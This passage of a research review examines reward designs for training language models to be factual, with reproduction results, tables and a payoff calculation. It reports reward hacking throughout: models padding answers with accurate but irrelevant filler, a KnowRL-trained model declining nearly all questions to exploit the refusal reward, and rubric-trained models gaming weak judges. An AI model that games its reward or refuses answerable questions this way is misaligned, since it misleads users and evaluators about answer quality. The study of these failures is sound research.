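Replacing the detail reward with the relevance bonus raised the win rate to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the precision reward alone. This version became the main model. When the reward combined precision, relevance and a heavily weighted detail score, the model made 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but its win rate dropped below 50% again.

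Models with similar precision can have very different win rates. For preference training, Chen and colleagues paired the two answers to each question that differed most in precision, provided their lengths were similar, because the model would otherwise have learned to write short answers. The trained model reached 67.8% precision, almost level with the main model, but its win rate was 16.6 points lower. The relevance bonus probably accounts for most of that difference, but not all of it, because reinforcement learning on precision alone also achieved a higher win rate than preference training, at 43.5%.

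### How strong the evidence is

All these results come from one fairly small base model, and model judges produced all the scores. Chen and colleagues did no human validation because of its cost. The win rates may therefore partly reflect known biases of model judges, such as scoring long answers higher.

The relevance bonus also resembles the final test. In training, the untrained Llama model wrote its own answer and judged whether the new one was better. In the test, GPT-4o compared the new answer with the untrained model's. A model trained to win the first comparison should do fairly well in the second, even though the judge is different, so the rise to 54.4% is weak evidence that people would find the answers more helpful. The win rate also varied, from 65.2% on one set of prompts and 59.8% on biographies to between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four sets.

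The falls in win rate are more convincing. Three of the four models whose win rates fell were not trained to win the comparison, and the fourth, trained with the heavy weight on detail, fell despite the relevance bonus. In all four, precision rose by more than 20 points, but the judge preferred the untrained model.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports an independent attempt to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method and four others. For Chen's method, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual prompts, but the number of supported claims fell. The reproduction used only about a tenth of the original training, so it doesn't show whether the full method works.

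It did find more answers like the one about Wildes. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a model trained without the relevance bonus said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The precision part of its reward for this answer was 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it gave facts about the Shaolin Temple, and the precision part was 0.84.

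The reproduction's figures don't show that training made such filler more common, though it concludes that models use filler to exploit the reward. The untrained model averaged 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and the model trained with the full reward averaged 1.1. On general factual prompts, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4 respectively. Filler clearly raises the reward, but a short training run may not be enough for a model to learn to produce more of it.

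The same work includes a reproduction of a method called FLAME on a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. FLAME trains on preference pairs that rank answers to factual questions by precision and other answers by how well they follow instructions. Its developers reported better factual precision and a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary preference training. In the reproduction, precision on biographies was 2.6 points higher than with ordinary preference training, but the win rate was only 37.7%. Some of the shortfall may come from using a newer judge and different reward models, since the original reward models weren't available.

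### Rewards that teach a model to say less

Chen and colleagues' models padded their answers, but the models in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained with a different reward, shortened theirs. An answer received a reward of 1 if none of its sentences was unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer with supported sentences therefore couldn't raise its reward, and a single unsupported sentence reduced it to 0.

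They compared this reward with several others on Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of Chen and colleagues' model. To measure coverage, they had language models write a list of required and optional points for each question, similar to a nugget list. The last column covers creative writing, a task unrelated to grounding, and shows how often a judge preferred the model's writing to a fixed baseline.

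| Reward | Fully grounded answers (%) | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Grounding only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 30.8 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6 |

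The grounding reward nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, cut coverage by about a quarter and halved the win rate in creative writing. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effects. The mixture in the fourth row, weighted 0.5 for grounding, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance, improved on the untrained model in every column, though its gain in grounding was less than half that of the grounding reward.

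The drop in coverage is less general than it looks in the table, because about 70% of it comes from biographies that the model had to write without a source. Coverage there fell sharply under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. On the other three test sets, average coverage fell only from about 0.48 to 0.43. The clearest loss was on the FACTS Grounding prompts, where the share of fully grounded answers rose from about 44% to 81%, but the number of claims halved and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

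A second model, with 8 billion parameters, lost more. In early runs its answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Even so, coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163 with one of the first two rewards in the table and to 0.223 with the other. (The main results and the appendix disagree about which was which.)

At the extreme, a model stops answering. KnowRL, another of the methods in the reproduction, is for short factual questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

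2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is less than 1 whenever p is below 2/3. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, four training runs ended with the model declining about 97% to 100% of questions. A run with a lower learning rate and an extra round of supervised training beforehand avoided this.

The released KnowRL model's score on 500 questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The score rose because it leaves out refusals, and the share of questions the model declined went from 10% to 93%.

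### Paying for the facts an answer needs

One remedy is to reward the model for stating particular facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, call their version dual-fact alignment. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important supported ones as a checklist of about eleven facts. The reward combines the share of the checklist that an answer states, its accuracy on those facts, and a small model's estimate of how truthful all the answer's claims are.

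Three further terms protect general quality: a score for the whole answer from a model trained on human preferences, with a weight of 0.1, and penalties for the wrong format and for answers longer than 850 tokens. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Recall here counts supported facts towards a target of 64.

| Factual part of the reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate (%) |
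|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.685 | 0.614 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8 |
| Checklist only | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6 |

Training for truthfulness alone again produced the most precise model and the lowest win rate, which was 15.3% on a harder set of questions. The general quality score seems to have been active in that run too, so a weight of 0.1 was too low to protect answer quality, and most of the protection came from the checklist. Recall on LongFact didn't fall, so a shortage of supported facts can't explain why the judge preferred other answers. The model's answers may have contained repetitive or marginal facts, but Li and colleagues don't analyse this.

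Li and colleagues' judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so its win rates are weak evidence about relevance. Those criteria may be why rewarding the number of claims had the opposite effect from the one Chen and colleagues found. When Li and colleagues added this reward to one based on FActScore, the win rate on LongFact rose from 29.6% to 70.3%. Their full method also worked on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but they tested truthfulness alone only at 14 billion.

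Rewards based on lists can cause the opposite problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Even when training used a strong judge, evaluators who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less relevant, less concise and less factually correct.

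Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge made the problem worse. At each stage of training, they took the criteria that the judge counted as newly satisfied by the medical model and measured the share that three stronger judges all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better judge. Training a larger model didn't help, since the share rose by about 25 points at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

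Several papers try to close these gaps. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines coverage with a precision measure that checks whether content is necessary as well as correct, so the facts about immigration law should lose credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers on a random selection of the criteria, which makes it harder for a model to tune its answers to a fixed list. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty ε for each claim, so a claim with probability p of being correct adds p − ε on average. This discourages guesses, but an irrelevant fact with a 0.99 probability of being correct would still earn almost full credit.

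Some training reduces false statements while leaving the number of claims almost unchanged. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training with rewards computed from a model's internal activations. The trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. This rules out gaming the score by simply making fewer claims, but the count doesn't show whether the claims were relevant.

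### Rewards for citations

Training for good citations goes back to OpenAI's WebGPT, whose reward came from human preferences between cited answers, according to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026). Newer rewards often check each claim automatically. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports and uses a model judge to score citation recall and precision claim by claim. An uncited factual claim gets zero for recall, but an uncited transition or summary gets full marks, and any uncited sentence gets full marks for precision. A report made up of transitions would therefore get full marks on both, so other parts of the reward, including a rubric, have to prevent that.

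*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a method that breaks a question needing several steps of research into the separate facts that lead to its answer. The agent gets credit for a fact only if it identifies the people or things involved, cites a page that supports the fact, and connects it to the final answer through other supported facts. A well-cited digression therefore gets no credit. But the method depends on synthetic questions whose chain of facts the developers already know, and a request such as "Who is Leon Wildes?" has no such chain.
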